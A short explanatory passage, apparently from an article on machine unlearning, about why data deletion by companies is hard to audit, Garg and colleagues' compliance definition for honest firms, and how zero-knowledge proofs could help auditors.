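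Deletions are even harder to audit because a company can keep a secret copy of the data. Garg and colleagues think a company cannot, in general, prove to a user that it deleted everything, although there are exceptions, such as when the company has limited storage. They therefore wrote their definition for honest companies that want to know whether their own systems comply.

A zero-knowledge proof could reduce the conflict, because the auditor could check the procedure without learning whose data the company removed. It wouldn't stop anyone who had downloaded both versions of the model from comparing them.
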